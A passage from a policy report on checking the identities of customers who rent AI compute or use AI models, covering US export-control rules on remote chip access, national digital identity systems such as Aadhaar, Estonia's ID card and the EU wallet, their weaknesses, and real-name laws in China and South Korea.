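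Critics also objected that serious attackers would use stolen identities. Some would, but a stolen identity costs money, can fail a check and leaves a record for investigators. Commerce offered a partial concession by letting providers with a good anti-abuse programme apply for an exemption. If a provider already detects attacks quickly, its programme might protect the public better than a file of passport scans.

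Heim and colleagues argued that the American approach was too narrow because it covered only foreigners, although an American developer could also build a dangerous model. They wanted providers to identify domestic customers who used compute at the frontier as well. Egan and Heim had suggested combining a light check for all cloud customers with a thorough one for those above the threshold.

Commerce accepted comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, which removed much of the basis for the AI reports. Commerce could still complete the identification programme under Trump's own 2021 order, which did not depend on Biden's, but the rule appears to remain a proposal.

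### Treating access like a shipment

Washington then shifted its attention from hackers to China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act and sent it to the Senate. The bill would amend the 2018 export-control law to let Commerce control remote access to chips as it controls their shipment. A second bill on cloud access, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. A statute would give such controls a firmer legal basis, because BIS had long maintained that renting out computing power was not an export.

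BIS had meanwhile begun to write customer checks into chip licences. In January 2026 it agreed to consider, case by case, exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Applicants must describe the recipient's KYC procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access by military users and other barred parties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. If the computing power will be rented out, they must also list the intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba.

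The government also had trouble with purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In 2026 BIS issued guidance on the licences these subsidiaries need. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used operations in countries like Malaysia to obtain high-end Nvidia chips without the required licences. BIS said the requirement had existed since 2023. It depends on where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it covers foreign subsidiaries.

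### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this test from buyers to renters. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. In January 2025 the embargoed countries included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

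The rule can apply to a data centre anywhere outside the United States. Under its text, a data centre in Norway needs the same care as one in an embargoed country if it has a large Chinese customer, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the new limits as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries. A data centre in Virginia seems to fall outside the rule because its chips never leave the country. The 2024 proposal would have covered its foreign customers.

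The duty continues after delivery, so a data centre that later takes on such customers must get its own licence, even if it had none when it bought the chips. One that already served them before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese companies from renting.

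**The threshold.** The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The export regulations rate each chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. (They count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as manufacturers usually do.) Multiplying by length stops a chip from earning a better score merely by using shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI developers have used widely, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

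989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

This agrees with an older US quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie equates with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so the threshold comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so some 330 of them are enough.

TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold measures how much work a customer has done in total. As a rough comparison, 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for training, perform a little under 10^25 operations a year. They would need about two years to match the computation used to train GPT-4, commonly estimated at 2 × 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach the threshold in Biden's order. The new rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the earlier schemes for AI training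 were meant to cover. It also covers customers who only run finished models, a use that Egan and Heim left for later work.

A low threshold discourages splitting a project but does not prevent it. The rule adds up chips across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work as one system. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running a finished model for users.

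BIS also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer at a site or to all of them together. It refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to computing power for "an entity". Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to the subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm and 1,500 to a reseller in Dubai, which sublets 400 of them to a laboratory in Beijing. Neither Chinese customer has 760 chips, but together they have 900. The data centre needs a licence only if the threshold applies to the combined total. In that case, it also has to know the ultimate parent of even its small customers to be sure of that total. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they address how it adds up compute.

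The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS considers them less dangerous. The rule therefore depends partly on what a customer does, not only on who it is. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. The provider would probably notice a very large training run, but recommender systems need training too. Heim and colleagues' findings suggest that a provider could not always tell the difference without looking at the customer's code, so it may have to rely on the customer's word.

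**Due diligence.** BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries. The duty also covers foreign chip factories. BIS's summary of the duty includes no minimum stake comparable to Egan and Heim's 25%. A cautious data centre would probably have to obtain each large customer's ownership chart, identify the ultimate owners, find out whether the customer sublets its chips, and repeat these checks when ownership or usage changes.

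The legal meaning of "knowledge" gives suppliers a reason to check customers properly. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer this awareness if a supplier deliberately avoided finding out. A data centre that never asks about a customer's parent company therefore cannot count on ignorance as a defence. A supplier has a much better defence if it asks and checks but is told a convincing lie, and companies that want to hide their owners will try to tell such lies.

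The duty to investigate is broader than the licence requirement. Due diligence should uncover the man in Shenzhen who owns the Singapore company in the earlier example. But he is not a parent company, so if the managers really run the business from Singapore, the data centre would not need a licence despite his ownership. BIS could, however, argue that the company's true headquarters are wherever he makes the decisions.

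The rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, whoever the customer is. Companies with a US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### Where a digital ID would help

The November rule depends mainly on the fourth of the five questions that a check may have to answer: which organisation the customer acts for and who controls it. The other two schemes depend on a wider range of the questions.

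| | Egan and Heim's scheme | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Anyone using frontier-scale compute | Foreign customers of US providers and their resellers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau |
| Threshold | Total operations, at first about GPT-4's level | None for the identity check | Capacity above 12,000,000 TPP |
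| Main questions | Who controls the organisation; owners' nationality; whether use has changed | Whether the evidence is genuine; whether the customer is foreign; who owns it | Who controls the organisation |
| Use for a person's digital ID | Confirming owners whom the customer has named | Confirming individual customers | Confirming representatives and named owners, but not the parent company |

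A director's digital ID is almost irrelevant to the November rule, as the Singapore example showed. The data centre has to look for the parent company in company registers, accounts and contracts.

Digital ID would be more useful for checking owners. If a customer names its beneficial owner, the owner could confirm his identity, and perhaps his nationality, more reliably with a digital ID than by emailing a passport scan. But an owner who wants to stay hidden will have someone else named in his place. Nationality also might not be enough, because BIS refers to persons "in" the listed countries. That may include a Canadian living in Shanghai, but it does not obviously include a Chinese citizen who has settled in Toronto.

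The 2024 proposal would have given digital ID the largest role, because many of the customers it covered would have been individuals renting small servers. An Estonian web designer could have proved her identity in a minute with her electronic ID, if the American provider accepted it. But to verify a Russian hacker the same way, the provider would have had to trust a credential from a government that may be sheltering or employing him.

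## How national digital identity systems prove who someone is

National digital identity systems replace the photograph of a document with a digital signature. The signer has two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. If someone later changes even one letter of the data, the check fails. A company that accepts this proof, known as a relying party, does not have to judge whether a document looks real, but it still has to know whose public keys to trust and make sure that the person online is the one the data describe.

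India keeps everyone's data in a central register and uses it to answer questions about people's identities. Estonia gives residents private keys on a card, and the EU is introducing phone wallets that hold signed data.

### India's central register

To enrol in Aadhaar, India's identity system, a resident gives their name, date of birth, gender and address, and an operator records their biometrics, traditionally ten fingerprints and both irises. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, then compares these biometrics with those already in the register to catch people who try to enrol twice. UIDAI issues a number only after this check, which is called de-duplication.

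To prove their identity to a bank, a customer gives it this number or a temporary 16-digit substitute, along with something for UIDAI to check, such as a fingerprint, a face scan, a one-time code or simply their name and address. Under UIDAI's *Aadhaar Authentication API Specification* (2019), the device encrypts these details as soon as it captures them. The bank then sends them through an intermediary that has a private line to UIDAI. The bank, the intermediary or both sign the request, according to *Implementation of Secure Authentication Technologies for Digital Financial Services* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

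UIDAI looks up the record with that number, compares the details and answers yes or no. It signs the answer, which contains no identity information, according to the regulations on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. The bank can therefore only check a name it already has.

The answer also includes a token, a string of characters that stands for this customer at this bank. The token is the same whenever the customer returns, but another company gets a different one for the same person. An AI company with access to Aadhaar could use the token to recognise a banned customer who came back with a new phone and email address. Two AI companies could not compare their tokens to find people they had both banned.

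Companies that need more than a yes or no can use a second service, e-KYC. With the customer's permission, UIDAI signs and sends their basic details and photograph, as its *Aadhaar eKYC API 2.5* explains. In December 2025, The Gazette of India's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulation 2025* added a third option, the Aadhaar Verifiable Credential. Mondaq's *Aadhaar Authentication and Offline Verification Amendment Regulations 2025* describes this as a signed file with limited personal details that the holder controls, so India is moving towards the wallet design.

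Cancelling an identity is simple in a central register. India's UIDAI can deactivate an Aadhaar number, and the next authentication request for it will fail. But a company that has already saved a customer's details won't learn of the cancellation unless it checks again.

### Estonia's private keys

An Estonian ID card contains a chip with two private keys, one for logging in and one for signing documents. For each key, a certification authority working for the state signs a certificate, a short file that ties the matching public key to the holder's name and personal code. The code is an 11-digit number that contains the date of birth and normally stays the same for life.

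When the holder logs in to a website, the site sends a new random number and the holder types a PIN. The chip signs the random number with its private key, which should never leave the chip. The website checks this signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks the certificate with the authority's public key. It then queries the authority to confirm that the certificate is still valid. A thief who has recorded an earlier login cannot reuse it, because the next random number will be different.

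Someone else can log in as the cardholder only with both the card and the PIN. Entering the wrong PIN three times blocks the key, and a holder who loses the card can phone a helpline to suspend the certificates. Estonians can also keep their keys on a SIM card (Mobile-ID) or use an app that splits the key between the phone and a server (Smart-ID), so that neither part can sign alone. Estonia is also preparing a digital wallet. *Digikukru I etapi analüüs* (2024), from the state's information system authority (RIA), includes plans for separate procedures to revoke the wallet and the identity data inside it.

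The login gives a relying party a verified name and a permanent personal number, but not a nationality. The certificate has a country field, but it contains "EE" for Estonia even if the holder is a Brazilian with e-residency, Estonia's digital ID for foreigners. An AI company that read this field as citizenship would mistake the Brazilian for an Estonian citizen, an error that a nationality rule is supposed to prevent.

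### Wallets and mobile driving licences

The EU Digital Identity Wallet, which every member state must offer by the end of 2026, is an app that stores signed credentials. The most important one contains the holder's basic identity data. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2977* (2024) requires states to check applicants at eIDAS level high, make sure each user's data set is unique within the country, and tie it cryptographically to one wallet.

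In Germany, the holder taps an ID card or electronic residence permit against a phone and enters a PIN. The country's only issuer reads and validates the chip, then signs a new credential containing data from it, according to the interior ministry's *German PID Rulebook (PID-DE)*. The credential also contains a public key, and the matching private key stays in secure hardware under the wallet's control.

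A company that wants to query wallets first has to register and declare which attributes it will ask for and why, according to BMI's *Wallet-Relying Party Authentication*. BMI's *Implementer guide* then describes an exchange that runs roughly like this:

1. The company sends a signed request with a list of attributes and a new random number.
2. The wallet displays the request. If the holder agrees, they unlock the private key, for example with a PIN.
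3. The wallet sends the requested attributes. It also signs the random number, the company's identifier and the time with its private key.
4. The company checks the issuer's signature against an official list of trusted issuers, and makes sure that the credential has not expired and that the issuer has not revoked it.
5. The company uses the public key in the credential to check the wallet's signature. If it matches, the credential came from the wallet that originally received it and is not a copy.

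The issuer protects each attribute separately, so the holder can reveal one and withhold the rest without spoiling the signature.

These steps show that the right wallet responded. To know that the right person was holding the phone, the company has to rely on the wallet's lock or compare the person's face with a signed portrait. The EU rules of 2024 made the portrait optional. When a draft made it mandatory, the EU's data protection supervisor objected because software could extract biometric data from it and the Commission had given no justification (EDPS, 2026). According to *eIDAS*, a summary by the software company iGrant.io, the final rules of July 2026 kept the portrait mandatory, but wallets have to warn users and get their explicit confirmation before disclosing it. Germany is leaving the portrait out for now.

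Revocation takes several steps because different organisations may run the wallet and issue the credential. *Revocation chaining*, also from iGrant.io, explains that when a holder reports a stolen phone, the wallet's provider revokes the wallet, the issuer notices and revokes the identity data, and only then can a relying party see the change. Germany's issuer publishes a status list, a long row of digits with one position for each credential. The credential contains its position and the list's web address so that the relying party can look it up. The EDPS warned that whoever runs an online validity service could learn from these lookups which companies a person deals with. Short-lived credentials reduce this problem. German ones last two months, and the wallet uses each copy only once.

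Mobile driving licences work in much the same way, and the EU wallet uses their data format as one of its two options. In the United States, a state's licensing agency signs the data, and the phone holds a private key that proves the licence is not a copy. The standard ISO/IEC 18013-5 covers use in person, where a bouncer or police officer uses a device to read the licence over a short-range connection and compares the portrait with the holder's face. ISO/IEC 18013-7 extends this to websites. The 2021 edition of ISO/IEC 18013-5 had no revocation list and instead relied on agencies to issue signed data that expired quickly and to keep replacing it.

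### Photographs and passport chips

A photograph of an identity document has no digital signature for a company to check, so software reads the text, looks for signs of tampering and compares the portrait with a selfie. Each test produces an estimate, and the company has to decide how much doubt to accept. A stricter setting stops more forgeries but also turns away more honest customers whose card is scratched or whose photo is badly lit.

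Well over 140 countries already issue passports with a signed chip, so comparing digital identity only with photographs makes it look better than it should. The standard comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. A phone app reads the printed lines at the bottom of the passport's photo page and uses them to unlock the chip. It then receives the holder's name, date of birth, nationality and portrait. The issuing state has signed hashes of these data (short codes that change if the data do), and the app checks the signature with that state's certificate. Many chips also contain a private key and use it to sign a random number, which exposes copied chips.

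The company still has to compare the portrait with a selfie, since the passport has no PIN. But it no longer has to guess whether the document is genuine, and the portrait is sharper than a photograph of a laminated page. The same software can read Indian, Estonian and Nigerian passports. In June 2026, Anthropic could in principle have used this method to confirm the nationality of any customer with a chip passport, though it could not have built the check and run it on hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

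The most useful thing a national identity system adds to a passport chip is probably repeated login. An Estonian can use her ID card every time she logs in to an account, so anyone who buys the account from her also needs the card and PIN. With a passport, the company would have to ask her for a new selfie each time. Neither method helps once she has created an API key and given it away.

The chip also cannot show that a passport has been lost, because its contents stay the same. Interpol keeps a database of stolen travel documents, but most private companies cannot search it. By contrast, anyone who accepts an Estonian certificate can check whether it is still valid. The passport chip does not contain an address either, so it cannot support regional rules like Anthropic's.

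Digital identity is less certain to show whether two accounts belong to the same person. Passport numbers change at renewal, and some people hold passports from two countries, so a banned customer may be able to return with a different document. India's token and Estonia's personal code would let a company recognize him. Germany's credential would do this less easily because it has no personal number, according to BMI's *German PID Reference for Relying Parties*. A company could compare names, dates and places of birth instead, but it would have to collect them from every customer. EDPS sees a risk that a permanent number, where a state includes one, would become the default key to all of a person's other data.

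### Which attributes each system certifies

| System | Distinct person | Name | Age | Residence | Nationality | Link to a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | Yes, through a separate token for each company | Confirmed, or sent through e-KYC | Date of birth, sometimes only declared | Address | No | No |
| Estonian login | Yes, through the personal code | Yes | Date of birth, within the code | No | No | Only by looking up the code in a company register |
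| EU wallet | Within one member state; personal number optional | Yes | Date of birth | Optional | Yes | Separate credential for the company |
| US mobile driving licence | Not reliably | Yes | Date of birth | Usually an address | Almost never | No |
| Passport chip | Not reliably | Yes | Date of birth | No | Yes | No |

Some of these documents do not prove nationality, which is easy to overlook because people often call them all "national ID". Aadhaar is for residents, and a foreigner can normally enrol after living in India for 182 days within a year. Under the Aadhaar Act of 2016, the number is not in itself proof of citizenship. UIDAI does not compare nationality when it checks a person's details, so a company cannot ask it to confirm someone's nationality.

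Ordinary American driving licences do not prove citizenship either, even if they meet the stricter federal REAL ID standard, which requires only that the holder be lawfully in the country. A few states, such as New York and Michigan, also issue "enhanced" licences, which are available only to US citizens. Putting an ordinary licence on a phone does not change this, because the nationality field in the mobile standard is optional and an agency that never checked citizenship has nothing to put in it.

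The EU wallet certifies nationality. German ID cards from before November 2019 have no nationality on the chip, so the issuer fills in "DE", which is reasonable because only German citizens can get that card. If the Brazilian developer in the earlier example lived in Berlin instead of Lisbon, her credential would come from her residence permit. It would list her nationality as Brazilian, with a separate field showing that the source was a permit.

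A more serious limit is that a credential may not show a second nationality. The EU format can list several, but a German credential lists only one, as does a passport. A company can therefore confirm that a customer is Canadian but can't rule out that he is also Chinese. This would not have mattered under the order of June 2026, which would have let American citizens use the models whatever other passports they held. But if a rule barred citizens of particular countries, dual nationals could evade it by presenting a document from their other country.

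The EU credential for companies holds a company's name and identifier, and can also hold its address and registration numbers. It has no field for the parent company or the owners, the details that matter most under the compute rule of November 2026.

### Errors, lost phones and faulty keys

A signature shows that nobody has changed the data since the issuer signed them, but not that the data were correct. Japan has had more than 7,400 reported cases of identity numbers linked to the wrong health information, according to Larkin and DiResta. When India set up Aadhaar, a third of its people had no birth certificate, and UIDAI still distinguishes verified dates of birth from declared and approximate ones. Some German cards lack the day or month of birth, so the wallet's issuer fills in the latest possible date. An age check may then turn away an adult for up to a year, but the filled-in date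 will not cause it to admit a child.

Remote enrolment could bring back the weaknesses of selfie checks. In April 2026 the EU set standards for setting up a wallet without visiting an office, according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes Implementing Act for remote EUDI Wallet onboarding*. A forger who passes the remote check once gets a genuine credential, and every company that accepts it will find a valid signature.

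Data can also go out of date. A German holder has to present the ID card again only about every two years, and the wallet's credential can last longer than the card. The law forbids using the credential after the data have changed, but it does not update automatically. Somebody who leaves Germany could keep showing a Berlin address for many months, and a foreigner's credential might remain valid after the residence permit it is based on expires.

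Account recovery is often easier to attack than the cryptography. A person who has lost their phone or forgotten their PIN can't prove their identity as usual, so the issuer needs another way to tell them from a thief. Fraudsters in Estonia have set up Smart-ID on their own phones by talking victims into entering their PINs. Germany requires the physical card and its PIN to set up a new wallet, and allows two wallets per card. If someone enrols a third, the issuer revokes the oldest. The limit prevents one card from supporting wallets on dozens of phones, but a thief with the card and PIN could still set one up before the owner reported the loss.

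A stolen phone is less dangerous by itself because the thief also has to unlock the wallet. BMI's *Status management* lists a lost phone and security flaws as reasons for revoking a wallet, and the holder's death as a reason for revoking the identity data. A copied fingerprint, unlike a wallet, cannot be replaced. Criminals in India have copied fingerprints from property records and used them to empty bank accounts through Aadhaar. Aadhaar holders can lock their biometrics to prevent further use.

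The best-known failure of the keys themselves happened in Estonia in 2017. Its cards then used RSA, a method in which the public key contains a number N, the product of two secret prime numbers p and q. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can compute the private key. This is normally far too slow, but the chip's manufacturer, Infineon, had used a shortcut to generate primes quickly. They all had the form

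p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the smallest primes (2 × 3 × 5 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a were secret, which left far fewer possibilities than for a truly random prime. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the pattern and estimated that breaking one key of the size on Estonian cards would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing power.

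An attacker would have needed only the public key, which Estonia published in a directory, and not the card or PIN. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards. Estonia closed the directory, suspended the certificates in November 2017 and let holders install new keys of a different type, which many did from home. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Estonia could recover quickly because websites already checked whether certificates were valid, so a suspension took effect everywhere at once. A credential that companies accept without such a check would have stayed usable until it expired.

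Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the announcement is not evidence that anyone can forge a passport chip or wallet credential. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Issuers therefore have a reason to move to those standards sooner, since the German guide still lists older elliptic-curve signatures.

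## Countries with and without strong digital identity compared

Digital identity helps an AI company check its customers only if the customers have it, the company is allowed to use it, and it confirms the fact that the rule depends on, such as nationality. India has enrolled almost everybody, but its system cannot confirm nationality. The EU wallet can, but very few people have one as of December 2026.

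### Enrolment, access and price

Estonia's ID card is compulsory, and 99% of residents have a digital ID, according to Larkin and DiResta. Singapore's Singpass, an app for logging in to government and private services, covers about 97% of citizens and permanent residents aged 15 and over. India had issued more than 1.38 billion Aadhaar numbers by July 2024, equal to over 96% of its population. This overstates the number of living people enrolled because it includes numbers issued to people who have since died. In November 2025 UIDAI said it had deactivated more than 20 million such numbers.

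High enrolment doesn't always mean strong checks. More than 90% of Brazilian adults had registered for the country's digital ID by 2024, but the ID has bronze, silver and gold levels, and bronze requires no biometrics. An AI company that accepted every level would know much less about some customers than others. Nigeria had issued 118.4 million digital IDs by March 2025, roughly one for every two people, and was aiming for 180 million by the end of 2026.

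Private companies can use Estonia's system if they sign a contract and the user consents. Foreign companies usually go through an intermediary. Singapore encourages businesses to connect to Singpass, although a company normally has to register in Singapore first. If the user agrees, Singapore's data service, Myinfo, can send a company the user's nationality from government records. A version for businesses can supply a list of a firm's directors and shareholders, which would help a data centre check who is renting its chips. But if a shareholder is another company, the data centre still has to find out who owns that company.

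India is more restrictive. In 2018 its Supreme Court struck down a provision that let private companies demand Aadhaar. Parliament partly reopened access in 2019, and since early 2025 companies have been able to apply to the government for permission to use Aadhaar in the public interest. An AI company would have to persuade officials that checking chatbot users' identities serves that interest.

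Prices are hard to compare because most are in private contracts, but India sets public rates. In 2021 it charged companies 0.50 rupees (roughly half a US cent) for a yes-or-no answer and 3 rupees (roughly three cents) for an e-KYC record. Stripe, a US payments company, has advertised a price of $1.50 for checking a photographed document and a selfie. At these prices, checking 100 million customers would cost $150 million with Stripe and a little over $3 million through e-KYC. A large company would negotiate a discount with Stripe, and the Indian price leaves out the cost of connecting to Aadhaar and protecting the data. The gap is still large enough to matter, especially if a company wants to repeat the check.

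| | Who has it | Private companies' access | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 99% of residents | By contract | Not in the login |
| Singapore | About 97% of citizens and permanent residents aged 15 and over | Yes, normally after registering in Singapore | Yes, if the user agrees |
| India | Numbers issued equal over 96% of the population | With government permission | No |
| China | Nearly all adult citizens have an ID card; about 6 million people had a network ID in May 2025 | Online platforms in China | Implied by the type of document |
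| EU wallet | Early users in a few countries | After registering | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No national ID; 9 to 10 million people use the government login | Through certified private services | Only from a passport or similar document |
| United States | No national ID; at least 20 states have moved towards mobile licences | Yes, but few online services accept them | Almost never |

### The EU wallet misses its deadline

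EU member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer a wallet, and by September only three had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In late October the online tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* also listed three wallets in production: Denmark's AltID, France Identité and Italy's IT-Wallet. All three still had to complete the EU's notification procedure, and AltID still lacked some functions of an EU wallet.

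A Latvian official was more pessimistic in December, saying that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). He may have been counting only certified wallets, since the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Even if an app works in its own country, it is of limited use to a foreign AI company until other countries recognise it.

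Latvia now expects to launch its wallet in the first half of 2027. Liang (2026), in *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*, reports that Germany's wallet will start on 2 January with around 40 partners. Estonia only invited bids in May 2026 and thought it could take about a year to sign a contract, according to the Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. The delay matters less in Estonia because residents already have a digital ID that works. In a 2026 document, the Council of the EU rated progress on 42 recommendations for digital policy and found "significant progress" only on the wallet. It noted that every member state was developing one, but developing a wallet is much easier than having one people can use.

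Even if the wallet had launched on time, AI companies would not have gained many verified customers, because people can choose whether to use it. Public services must accept it from the end of 2026, and some private companies, in fields such as banking, telecoms and health care, must do so from the end of 2027. The Information System Authority does not include AI companies in its examples of such companies. EU law also requires "very large online platforms" to accept the wallet from users who want to log in with it, but this would apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designated it as such a platform.

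### The UK cancels its scheme

The United Kingdom has no national digital ID and, since July 2026, no plan to introduce one. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had announced a compulsory scheme in September 2025, mainly to stop people from working illegally. A month earlier, 57% of people in an Ipsos poll had supported a national ID card, according to Bangor University's *Mandatory digital ID cards abandoned* (2026). Nearly 3 million people then signed a petition against the plan, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026).

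The government dropped the compulsory part in January 2026. On 13 July, in *Digital verification at scale* (2026), the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA), which oversees private identity services, still promised a free, voluntary ID by 2029. Five days later a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, who was about to replace Starmer, said Burnham would scrap the scheme, according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026).

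The digital ID programme that Burnham cancelled was still mostly plans. The government had spent around £15 million on it, and technical work had not started. The official estimate for the whole programme was £1.8 billion over three years, but nobody had set that money aside. The government is keeping GOV.UK One Login, its single login for public services, and its wallet app, which is due to hold digital driving licences, according to PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026). About 9 to 10 million people were using One Login in January, a minister told the House of Lords in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

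The Bangor article blames the scheme's failure on compulsion, since Britons already accept digital ID in their health and banking apps. Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, blame rushed and secretive planning. They also point out that nobody explained why employers who ignored paper documents would check digital ones. The same problem would arise with a cloud reseller that makes money by not asking who its customers are, because a better ID only helps companies that want to check.

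Private services already do part of what Starmer had planned for the state to do. A statutory register lists more than 60 certified services, most of them private, and government guidance makes them the preferred way to check identities under money-laundering rules. In September 2026 the government let pubs and shops in England and Wales accept digital proof of age. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) welcomed the extra choice but warned the government not to let digital ID become compulsory in practice.

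This register may be the most useful part of the British system for AI access. The alcohol rules allow the use of any registered service that has verified the customer's age to a "medium" level of confidence. A law on AI models could allow identity checks in the same way, and customers could then choose which service to trust. This approach would work less well for checking citizenship, because these services mostly rely on documents that people already have. In the 2021 census, about one in seven people in England and Wales had no passport.

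### The United States has licences instead

The United States has never had a national ID card, and opposition to one comes from both left and right. Even common standards for state driving licences, which Congress required in the REAL ID Act of 2005, were not enforced at airports until May 2025.

*America needs a digital identity strategy* (Wilkinson, 2025) reports that at least 20 states had moved to launch mobile driving licences or IDs by September 2025. People could use them at some airports and bars, but hardly anywhere online. Wilkinson wants the federal government to set common standards without creating a national ID, and to stop issuers from learning where people use their credentials. He is director of government affairs at Persona, the contractor that checks documents for OpenAI and Anthropic, which has an interest in these rules. More online checks would bring Persona business,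 but signed licences could make its work of judging photographs less valuable.

In January 2025, President Biden ordered federal agencies to encourage the use of digital IDs. President Trump removed that provision in June, and the White House argued that it could have helped illegal immigrants claim benefits.

The US Department of Homeland Security runs a system called SAVE, which benefit agencies and election officials use to check people's citizenship. Its records can be out of date for people who recently became citizens, and AI companies cannot use it to check their customers. These companies therefore have to rely on passports, and only about half of Americans have a valid one.

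### China's real-name rules

China already requires real-name registration for much of the internet. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that offer phone service, messaging or online publishing to refuse customers who do not provide their real identity. Users can appear under a nickname as long as the company knows who they are.

Phone companies do most of the identity checks. They must see an identity document before they sell a SIM card, and since December 2019 they have also had to scan the buyer's face. A website can then send a code to the customer's phone and rely on the phone company's check. This costs the website almost nothing and doesn't require it to see the identity document. But the code only shows that the user has access to a phone that somebody registered.

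In China, AI services come under rules on "deep synthesis", a term that includes AI-generated text, images and sound. Since January 2023, these rules have required providers to verify users' identities before letting them publish content. Providers can do this with a phone number, an ID card number, a company's registration code or the national network identity system. A draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have required every user to provide real identity information, but the final version dropped this requirement. In practice, people in China commonly log in to chatbots with a mobile number.

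Regulations for the national network identity system took effect on 15 July 2025. A user downloads an app, holds their ID card against the phone to read its chip, and scans their face. The state then issues a "network number", a string of letters and digits that stands for the person without revealing their name. A platform that accepts this number may not also demand the user's name and ID number unless a law requires it or the user agrees.

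The system therefore reduces what private companies know about their users, but the state can still link the number to a person. The system is voluntary, and state media reported about 6 million users in May 2025. This was around half a percent of China's internet users, so online services still used phone numbers to identify nearly everyone.

China's experience suggests that compulsory registration takes years to enforce and that people find ways around it. The social network Weibo had until March 2012 to verify everyone who posted, but its owner, Sina, told American investors that spring that it had not done so. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong found signs that the rule may have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects.

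Registration also created a demand for other people's identities. Chinese prosecutors charged about 129,000 people in 2021 with assisting online crime, an offence that often involves selling or lending a SIM card or bank account. These prosecutions show that the authorities can trace many such cards to the people who registered them, and that many people will sell a verified identity despite severe penalties. How much misuse the rules prevent is unclear, because China introduced them alongside censorship and police campaigns that had some of the same aims.

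### South Korea's real-name law

In July 2007, South Korea, a democracy, began requiring the largest portals and news sites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The government wanted to reduce abuse and defamation. In 2009 it extended the law to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day, or about 150 sites. The Constitutional Court ended the requirement five years after it began.

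Users could still post under a pseudonym. Sites generally verified them by asking for a name and resident registration number, the 13-digit number the state gives every citizen, and checking that the two matched. This was weak identity proofing, because anyone who knew another person's name and number could enter them.

The law had only a small effect on abuse. According to the regulator's figures, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total to 13.0% in about a year. A study of one large forum found that abuse hardly changed, although the number of participants fell by more than two-thirds. Other research found less swearing across several sites, so the law probably had some effect on behaviour, but it seems to have discouraged ordinary users at least as much as abusive ones.

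Foreign companies could also avoid the law. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of verifying users. Koreans could still upload and comment by choosing another country in their settings. An AI check that applies only to domestic companies would have the same weakness.

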